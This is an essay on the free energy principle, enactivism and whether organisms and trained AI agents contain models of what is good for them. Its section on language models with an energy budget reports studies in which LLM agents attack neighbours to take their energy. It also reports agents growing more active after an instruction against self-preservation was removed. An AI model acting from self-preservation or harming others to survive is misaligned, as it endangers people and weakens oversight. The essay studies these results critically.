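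- $D_{KL}$ measures the mismatch between the current belief and $p(s \mid o)$, the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the reading. It is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise.
- $-\ln p(o)$ is the surprise of the reading.

Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on 37 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the sensor's error also has a standard deviation of 1 degree. The body has cooled, and the sensor reads 35. The belief is a bell curve with the width given by Bayes' rule, but it is still centred on 37.

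| Moment | Reading | Centre of belief | Mismatch | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading arrives | 35 | 37 | 1.00 | 2.27 | 3.27 |
| Belief changes | 35 | 36 | 0 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Body warms up | 37 | 37 | 0 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

The belief moves to 36 as a compromise between the prior and the reading. *From Representation to Enactment* (2025) expresses this compromise by writing free energy as complexity (how far the belief departs from the prior) minus accuracy (how well it accounts for the reading). Changing the belief removes the mismatch but not the surprise. To reduce the surprise, the body has to change the reading, for instance by shivering. Active inference is Friston's theory of how organisms do both.

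The prior determines which temperature counts as good. If it were centred on 35, a reading of 35 would have a surprise of 1.27 and a healthy reading of 37 a surprise of 2.27. Minimising surprise under the same formula would then mean cooling a healthy body.

So the prior can't simply be a forecast. Someone who falls through ice should predict a falling temperature, but if 34 degrees became the expected state, shivering would no longer reduce surprise. Active inference handles this by comparing possible plans. For each plan $\pi$, it calculates an expected free energy over future times $\tau$:

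$$G(\pi) = \sum_{\tau} \mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln q(s_\tau \mid \pi) - \ln p(s_\tau, o_\tau)]$$

Here $q$ is the prediction of what will happen under the plan, while $p$ is still highest at 37. If shivering would bring the reading to 37 and keeping still would let it fall to 34, the predicted surprises are 1.27 and 3.52, so shivering is better by this measure. The word "expect" now covers both a prediction, which should follow the evidence, and a preference, which should hold despite it. The preference works like a thermostat's set point, but it covers a range of temperatures and specifies how bad each departure is.

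### Having a model and being one

The formula does not determine whether an organism contains the quantities $p$ and $q$. On one interpretation, the organism *has* a model. Some part of the organism, such as a network in the brain, stores the prior, and other parts compare sensory input with the prior and choose actions. On the other interpretation, the organism *is* a model, meaning that an observer can describe the whole organism as if it were making such inferences.

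Friston and two co-authors use the language of the second reading in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), where they write that anything in a certain kind of steady state "can be construed as" performing an elementary sort of Bayesian inference. A system is in a steady state in this sense if the probability of finding it in each of its states no longer changes, even though the system itself keeps moving. The argument goes roughly as follows:

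1. Divide the variables into internal states, external states and a "Markov blanket" between them. The blanket consists of sensory states, which internal states don't directly influence, and active states, which external states don't directly influence.
2. Assume that the whole arrangement is in a steady state, and that internal and external states are statistically independent once the blanket states are known.
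3. Each blanket state then goes with an average internal state and with a probability distribution over external states. An observer can treat the internal state as encoding that distribution, which becomes its "belief".
4. On average, the internal and active states then change in ways that look like steps to reduce free energy.

The same paper also describes how to build simulations, where the order is reversed. A researcher writes down a generative model, including its priors, and solves the equations to produce a system that behaves accordingly. Here the priors do define the steady state. A program that stores the value 37 and computes free energy has a model in the ordinary sense.

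Only the first reading conflicts with the enactive claim. If a mammal's brain stores a preferred temperature and uses it to choose between shivering and sweating, the mammal contains a record of something good for it. Heating and cooling could also balance without such a record, as insulin and glucagon can, so physiologists would have to look for one.

The second reading can hold even if the system contains no record at all. Suppose a stone lies on a hotplate in a draughty room, and its temperature varies around 37 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Its temperatures follow the same bell curve as the prior in the example, so an observer can say that the stone "expects" 37. If someone switches the hotplate off, the stone reaches a temperature that is very surprising under that curve, but nothing bad has happened to it. As with the good regulator theorems, the fact that a description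 fits a system doesn't show that the system contains what is described.

Some of Friston's collaborators want to keep the principle while avoiding the first reading. In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) argue that other researchers have misunderstood the generative model and the belief by confusing the principle with related Bayesian theories. They call active inference "enactive inference". Their interpretation makes the principle easier to reconcile with enactivism, but weakens the claim that expectations explain what the organism does. If the prior only summarizes the organism's usual temperature, it can't also maintain that temperature.

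### The criticism by Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer

Several writers have claimed that the free energy principle includes or even replaces the theory of autopoiesis. In 2022 Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argued that these claims rest on misreadings and that the principle, as it then stood, was incompatible with enactivism. They didn't reject free energy models as tools for particular problems, or claim to have proved that no future version could succeed.

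Their main objection concerns the steady state, which is central to versions such as *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019). The past of a system in a steady state eventually stops affecting it, but an organism's past continues to shape it. Embryos develop, caterpillars become butterflies, and people learn to drive. Such changes can add or remove variables, or change how they interact, as well as changing their values. A butterfly has different needs from a caterpillar, so no single distribution of usual states describes what is good for the animal throughout its life.

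A defender could treat the whole life cycle as one large steady state, an idea that the philosopher Andy Clark has explored. This works quite well for a hibernating animal, which is warm every summer and cold every winter, but badly for a caterpillar, which changes once and never goes back. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer add that if a person's switches between activities followed a fixed distribution, all those activities would be routine, and there would be no place for learning something new. The defender could instead claim only that organisms pass through a series of temporary steady states. But then the principle leaves out what happens between those states, which is what enactivists most want to explain. They compare this to assuming that the Earth is flat, which is often a good approximation but gives no way to work out where it fails.

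They also argue that adaptivity, by definition, breaks the steady state. A system that turns away from the viability boundary has to change its own workings or its relation to the environment, and its old pattern of motion then no longer holds. This seems too strong. A cell that searches for food whenever its energy is falling follows the same rule all its life. If food patches appear and disappear at a constant average rate, the share of time the cell spends at each energy level could be steady too. The argument better fits changes such as metamorphosis, after which the old rule no longer describes the animal.

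A separate objection is that a system can persist without producing or regulating itself. A crystal, for example, persists but isn't autopoietic. Friston acknowledged in 2013 that distinguishing an organism from a petrified stone takes more than low entropy. The mathematics also assumes that a Markov blanket exists, whereas a cell has to make its membrane. In addition, many influences cross an organism's boundary without passing through anything like a sense organ. Weightlessness, for instance, makes an astronaut's bones less dense directly, rather than by giving them information to act on. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer consider this a challenge rather than an outright incompatibility, because much depends on what counts as internal and external.

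Considering death clarifies the difference between persisting and regulating. Suppose an animal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each day. The probability that it is still alive falls to about 37 per cent after 1,000 days and keeps falling. If being dead is one of the possible states, the only distribution that never changes is the one in which the animal is certainly dead. A researcher can avoid this by describing the animal's usual states while it is alive. That is a reasonable approximation, but it relies on a distinction between living and dead states that doesn't come from the distribution.

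### Replies that drop the steady state

Friston and his collaborators have since emphasized a version of the principle that concerns paths. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) defines the surprise of a state $x$ at time $\tau$ as $-\ln p(x,\tau)$. For a whole path from a starting state $x_0$, it defines a corresponding quantity, $-\ln p(x[\tau] \mid x_0)$. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) does not assume that a steady state exists, and *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) also applies the principle to paths without one.

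This answers the objection about caterpillars as far as the steady state goes, because it doesn't require a butterfly to turn back into a caterpillar. If nine in ten caterpillars of a certain age become butterflies, that path has a surprise of about 0.1, and all other paths together have a surprise of about 2.3. But the usual path need not be a good one. If a parasite killed nine in ten of the caterpillars it infected, the least surprising path for an infected caterpillar would end in death. Judging recovery to be better would require a preference that doesn't come from how infected caterpillars usually fare.

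In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) reply for those who want to combine the two views. They concede that the principle applies to swinging pendulums, which an observer can describe as inferring each other's hidden states. They call this "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, a system selects actions that reduce its expected future free energy, and so changes its relation to its surroundings. Their example is a simulated bacterium, built by Tschantz and colleagues, that learned to climb a chemical gradient this way.

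They appeal to metastability to account for history. A metastable system keeps returning close to certain patterns without settling into any of them, and they argue that such a system can learn in a way that depends on its past. They admit that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models this would require. They also think the principle needs enactivism to explain why anything matters to an agent.

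The distinction between mere and adaptive inference separates bacteria from pendulums, but it again raises the question of whether bacteria have a model. A simulated agent that scores its options by expected free energy uses stored predictions and preferences. If real bacteria work the same way, they contain a model of what is good for them. But the known chemistry of *E. coli* suggests that they only behave as though they did, in which case the simulation describes their regulation without showing how it works.

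### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent critics have mostly focused on self-production. In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), as summarised by MIT (2026), Kathryn Nave argues that a framework built around stability is inadequate for organisms because they are inherently unstable. In *What Drives the Brain?*, Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) propose an alternative in which some disorganisation helps an organism by allowing it to reorganise in ways nobody could have specified in advance. *A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that power grids and candles, like organisms, may have steady-state descriptions, so such a description can't show which systems produce their own boundaries.

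*A Tale of Two Principles* (Guénin--Carlut, 2026) is the most developed attempt at reconciliation. It accepts much of the 2022 criticism and limits Friston's classical principle to behaviour within a given structure. In Guénin--Carlut's view, the path-based version has the same limit because it also describes movement through a space of variables fixed in advance. Dropping the steady state therefore doesn't explain how new variables come to matter.

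For that, Guénin--Carlut turns to a second version of the principle, which Chris Fields, Friston and others first formulated for quantum systems. The argument doesn't require organisms to use quantum effects. In this version, what an agent can observe depends on how it interacts with the world, and those interactions can make new distinctions matter to it. Someone who learns a language, for example, comes to act on differences between sounds that used to mean nothing to them. The agent also has to do work to maintain its boundary. If its free energy fell to zero, agent and environment would no longer be separate systems.

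Guénin--Carlut connects the two versions through constraints, which are structures that shape a process but stay fixed while it happens. Blood vessels direct the flow of blood from second to second, but the body's tissues build and repair the vessels over days and months. The classical principle would describe the flow, and the second version would describe how the vessels change.

This division of labour suits an enactivist much better than the claim that one principle covers everything, but it is still mainly a conceptual proposal. Guénin--Carlut acknowledges that no standard statistical test can show that a system produces new variables in the required sense, and suggests only cautiously that biological development depends on producing them. The proposal also leaves the status of preferences open. A bacterium's response may sort chemicals into what Guénin--Carlut calls "good" and "bad",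 but *E. coli* illustrates that it can do so without storing a prior expectation.

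## Trained artificial agents

Researchers can read every number in an artificial agent, whereas biologists have to infer from the outside what a bacterium's parts do. Training also gives artificial agents skills that nobody programmed, so an agent might learn a model of what is good for it even if its designers didn't build one in, or regulate itself without such a model even if they expected to find one.

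### A controller that catches circles

In 2003 Beer published a detailed analysis of a simulated agent that moves left and right along a line while circles and diamonds fall toward it. It must catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Seven distance sensors feed five interconnected neurons, which drive two motor neurons. A genetic algorithm chose the connection strengths, scoring agents on how close they ended up to each object.

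The best agent centres itself under the falling object and sweeps back and forth beneath it before either staying or moving away. Beer first treated the neurons, the body and the object as one dynamical system and followed how its state changed during a trial. He then separated the agent from its environment to study how each affects the other, and finally examined how the neurons produce the agent's side of the interaction. This let him explain the catching and avoiding without treating any neuron as a representation of "circle" or "diamond".

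Virgo and colleagues cite this work as an example of a task apparently done without a model, although by their own theorem an observer can attribute beliefs to any successful regulator. A defender of representation could add that the agent's neurons must be in different states after it scans a circle than after it scans a diamond, or it would treat the two alike. Those states depend on earlier sensor readings, much as methylation in *E. coli* depends on earlier concentrations. So Beer's agent is good evidence that sorting objects doesn't require stored descriptions of them, but it doesn't rule out every kind of internal trace.

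The circle-catching agent is not much help in understanding norms. Catching circles does nothing for the agent, and selecting for the opposite score would have produced one that catches diamonds. As with the robot whose sensors Di Paolo swapped, the selection procedure set the standard of success.

### Agents with simulated needs

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Designers usually attach the reward to something outside the agent, such as points in a game. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that animals compute reward from the state of their own bodies. They define an animal's drive as its distance from a set point:

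$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

Here $h_i$ is the current level of a variable such as water or glucose, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and $n$ and $m$ control how steeply the drive grows. An outcome that changes the levels by $K$ earns a reward equal to the drop in drive:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Take an animal with two needs, water and food, and let $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. If the animal is 3 units short of water and has enough food, its drive is 9. A drink of 1 unit lowers the drive to 4, so the reward is 5. If the animal is only 1 unit short of water, the same drink gives a reward of 1. If it is 3 units short of both water and food, the drink lowers the drive from about 12.7 to 9.8, so the reward is only 2.9. This fits the finding that one strong need makes animals less interested in satisfying another.

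These agents store set points, which are needed to compute the reward. The reward formula doesn't include the limits of survival. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point with no information about which actions were good. In a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents in shorter runs, the largest deviation was 61. If deviations above 100 were fatal, all these agents would have survived without storing that limit or coming near it. Enactivists say that a cell can also stay within its limits without storing them, but these agents do so by storing a target.

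Unlike Ashby's relay, the reward responds to the direction of change. It is positive when the body moves toward the set point and negative when it moves away. For the reward to keep the agent stable, later rewards must count for less than earlier ones. Suppose an agent with a drive of 4 can go straight to its set point or pass through a state with a drive of 10. The direct route earns 4 and then 0, and the detour earns −6 and then 10, so both add up to 4. If each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth, the detour's total falls to 3 while the direct route's stays at 4. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with such discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps deviations smallest.

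Learning also lets these agents act before anything has gone wrong. In an animal experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulated, a cue came before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature shrank. On the ninth day, the cue came without ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Their response to the cue is a good candidate for a representation because it stood in for a chill that had not happened yet, and it misled them when no ethanol followed.

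Taste can mislead in a similar way. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that animals estimate the benefit of food and drink by taste and smell because digestion is slow. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it to the stomach. Saccharin attracts animals because it tastes sweet, even though it has no calories, much as galactose attracts mutant *E. coli* that can't use it. Keramati and Gutkin also cite Conant and Ashby's theorem to argue that regulation requires a model of the environment. The theorem doesn't establish this, and the ethanol experiment is better evidence that some animals learn to predict their surroundings.

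Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal with two nutrient levels. Each level had a target of 0, and the animal died if either left the range −1 to 1. Eating a blue or red ball raised the matching level by 0.1. The reward was 100 times the drop in squared distance from the target, minus small costs for effort and bad posture. With the blue nutrient at −0.5 and the red at 0.2, eating a blue ball would earn 100 × (0.25 − 0.16) = 9 before those costs, and eating a red ball would earn 100 × (0.04 − 0.09) = −5.

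When Yoshida and colleagues gave the simulated animals different metabolisms, the same reward formula produced three patterns of compromise between nutrients that biologists have found in real animals. The simulated animals' diets therefore depended on their bodies as well as their targets. After training, the researchers froze the network that controlled the legs, so the animals no longer needed to compute a reward. The target of 0 had shaped the network's connections, but the trained network did not necessarily store it as a separate value.

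Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, trained an agent without specifying a target level. The agent plays Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to keep flapping and pass through gaps between pipes. Instead of the game's points, the agent receives a signal that is 1 while it is still in the game and 0 otherwise. It tracks how often each value occurs and acts to avoid surprising ones. Even before learning, it lasted roughly 19 to 62 steps per game, so it nearly always measured 1, and a 0 was surprising. The agent learned to fly through the gaps.

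An agent can acquire a preference for remaining in the game from its own history. But it stores that preference as a probability, and the designers supplied both the rule of avoiding surprise and a signal that directly shows whether the agent is still in the game. Ovalle and Lucas acknowledge that they assume the agent can measure its own integrity.

### Capable agents and world models

Machine-learning researchers call an environment model a world model, although *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they also use the term for other things, such as video generators. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use it for a set of estimates of how likely each state is to follow each action. They prove that an agent contains such a model if the following conditions hold:

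- The environment has a finite number of states, any of which the agent can reach from any other, and its rules don't change.
- The agent has at least two actions, sees the full state of the environment, and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent can pursue any goal made up of a sequence of at most $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. It succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would.

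The proof includes a method for extracting the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An investigator tells a robot to push it ten times and to aim for one of two outcomes, the door opening at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The robot's first move must show which it has chosen. With $r = 6$, "more than 6" has a 65 per cent chance of success, so the best robot chooses that. With $r = 7$, "at most 7" has a 62 per cent chance, so it switches. From the switch at 7 out of 10, the investigator can infer the door's probability of opening without looking inside the robot or watching the door.

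A less competent robot may switch at the wrong point. If it is only guaranteed to do half as well as possible, it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8. In general, for a true probability $P$, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with $\delta = 0.2$, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals with 51 subgoals, and about 0.035 if it can handle 501. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent must have a model accurate to within 0.1 if it achieves that rate on goals with 501 subgoals.

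Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after the next action. To open a door at once, a robot only needs to identify the action most likely to open it. It would choose the same action whether that action worked 90 per cent of the time or 30, as long as the alternatives were worse. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour.

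As Richens and colleagues point out, the model in this theorem is much more substantial than Conant and Ashby's, because it contains the information needed to predict what the environment will do. It also depends less on the observer than the beliefs in the 2025 regulator theorem do. If the robot switched at 3, its behaviour would fit the wrong probability for the door. But Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model. The theorem does not show where the information is in the agent, or whether the agent uses it to plan.

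Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe, if $\delta$ is below one half. For agents that don't act at random, choices between just two sequences of subgoals are enough. The extension to hidden environments applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, an odd consequence that Cifuentes discusses. The goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. The goals also have no deadline, so after the first move the agent can wander at random until it succeeds. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delay were harmful, as it is for any organism that can starve.

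Neither version applies to *E. coli*, which cannot take on thousands of different goals. A person comes much closer to doing so. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals that had to solve new tasks on the first attempt, because failure could kill them, would have needed world models.

Even then, the theorem concerns a model of the agent's surroundings, not of what is good for the agent. The investigator supplies each goal, and the same agent would have to pursue "reach the food" and "stay away from the food" equally well. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from behaviour and a world model. Their own method derives a world model from behaviour and a goal. The world model doesn't determine the goal, so an agent could have a perfect model of its surroundings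 without any record of what keeps it in existence.

### Language models with an energy budget

Language models learn to predict human text, and with memory and tools they can act as agents. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models from 2024 and 2025 in control of agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 from a food source, and dies if it runs out. Agents can also reproduce, share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explain these rules but don't tell the agents to survive.

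In one test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In another, Masumori and Ikegami told a single agent to fetch treasure from the north, and warned that it would have to cross poison and would soon die if it stepped on it. Six of the models behaved as follows:

| Model | Attacked neighbour | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed instruction despite poison |
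|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |

All six models followed the instruction every time when the path was safe. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy with its neighbour in 83 per cent of trials. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition, so small differences mean little.

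Masumori and Ikegami describe the attacks as evidence of "genuine survival instincts", but the results of the two tests don't suggest a single drive. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials yet always headed into the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked but usually refused to cross. Killing the neighbour could also extend survival only briefly. An agent that stays put with 20 units of energy lasts about 20 steps, and with no food on the grid, the neighbour's energy would at most roughly double that.

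The game condition is the best evidence about where the behaviour comes from. It added only the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." The energy rules and the consequences of running out stayed the same, but GPT-4o's attacks fell from five in six trials to about one in six. If the attacks came from the agent's precarious situation, that sentence should have made no difference. The drop makes sense if the model continues a story about starvation differently from a story about a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour didn't change, so this explanation may not hold for every model. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to training text, which is full of human reasoning about survival. Their agents also read their energy as a number in the prompt, so they resemble Maturana's pilot with his dials more than a cell whose metabolism is slowing down. A stronger test would keep the rules and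 replace "energy" and "die" with invented words.

Some newer simulations can't settle whether an agent can regulate itself without an internal model of what is good for it, because they give agents more information about survival. In *The Energy Society* (2026), generating each word fragment uses some of an agent's energy, but the prompt also makes survival the agent's main motivation. The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) receive explicit reports of their remaining energy and lifespan.

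In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) used real money instead of simulated energy. They gave six language-model agents memory, internet access and a budget that paid for each call to the model. An agent counted as dead when its budget ran out. None earned enough to keep going on a starting balance of $600, so after several weeks the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. The first income any agent earned on its own was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of its essays on day 85.

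The agents became much more active without prompting during the experiment, but this was after the researchers had deleted a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life. Masumori and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate the effect of this change from behaviour that emerged by itself. They also observe that a model that competently solves problems people set is much worse at finding the problems it would have to solve to keep itself running.

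The budget makes these agents depend on their own actions in a way that simulated energy does not, at least until the allowance begins. But if the money runs out, the model and the agent's memory files can remain on a disk, and somebody can restart the agent, just as they could plug a thermostat back in.

### The enactive verdict

Di Paolo's view of robots is that one built to flee from danger only acts scared, because nothing is at stake for it. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a similar verdict on language models. They apply three conditions for agency from earlier enactive work:

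1. Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
2. Normativity: this activity gives it norms, because it would break down if it did not act in certain ways.
3. Interactional asymmetry: the system regulates its exchanges with the world by those norms, so that it is the source of its actions.

On this view, language models clearly lack individuality, because running a model neither builds nor maintains it. They lack normativity because nothing they do puts them at risk, and because engineers choose the error measure used to train them. A prompt starts each response, but the model's own output then influences what comes next, so language models meet the last condition only in part. Barandiaran and Almendros call such a model a "library-that-talks" but say it can still have large effects on its users.

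Their evidence for these claims varies in strength. They argue that models don't detect their own mistakes unless somebody asks, but they also report that newer reasoning models check themselves without being asked. And the claim that nothing remains in a model after it has responded fits a model on its own better than an agent like those in *OpenLife*. Those agents rewrite the files that shape their next session, and background processes strengthen and prune their memories. A defender could compare this with habits, which Barandiaran also accepts as a source of norms. But a stored file doesn't fade when the agent stops using it, so it isn't precarious in the way a pianist's skill is.

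Functionalists reject the conditions themselves. They define mental properties by what a system's internal states do, so a language model that draws sound inferences from a model of the world could be an agent regardless of what keeps it running. The philosopher Luciano Floridi instead describes such systems as "agency without intelligence", because they can act without direct outside control. Barandiaran and Almendros think this counts too much as action, since being blown toward a bicycle differs from reaching for it. Their example is a good reason not to count every output as an action, but it doesn't show that only a self-producing system can have purposes. A functionalist could explain the difference by the role a stored goal plays in reaching.

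The disagreement matters less to the question of internal models. Both sides can accept that a language model contains much information about the world, including what people have written about staying alive. Enactivists deny that any of this information is about what is good for the language model, because they think nothing is good for it.

### Building self-regulation into machines

Some researchers want to give artificial systems needs of their own. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes that agents monitor internal variables such as energy, heat, mechanical strain and uncertainty. Each variable has a preferred range, and the agent pays a cost when it leaves that range. The agent's reward is then

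$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda c_H$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for doing its job, $c_H$ is the total cost of its internal deviations, and $\lambda$ determines how much they matter.

Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for serious internal damage, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a robot should stay below 60 degrees and receives a penalty of 1 for each degree above that. At 70 degrees with $\lambda = 1$, a task worth 30 still leaves a reward of 20, so continuing is better than earning nothing. With $\lambda = 5$ the reward is −20 and the robot should stop, but it should continue if the task is worth 100. To rule this out, the designer would need a penalty that grows without limit or a separate rule that stops the robot.

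The proposal also lets internal problems change how the agent makes decisions. A robot running low on energy could become more cautious, or explore more to find a charger. Animals use both strategies, and here too the designer decides which one the robot uses.

These machines would regulate themselves in a useful sense, but they would contain more stored targets than most present systems because the designer must specify a range for every variable. Candia-Rivera concedes that embodied AI acts without "genuine concern" and that its objectives come from outside. A real robot has some limits that nobody chose, such as the temperature at which its processor fails. A designer could measure these limits and set the ranges to match. The robot would then have an accurate record of what keeps it working, but it still wouldn't make or repair its own processor.
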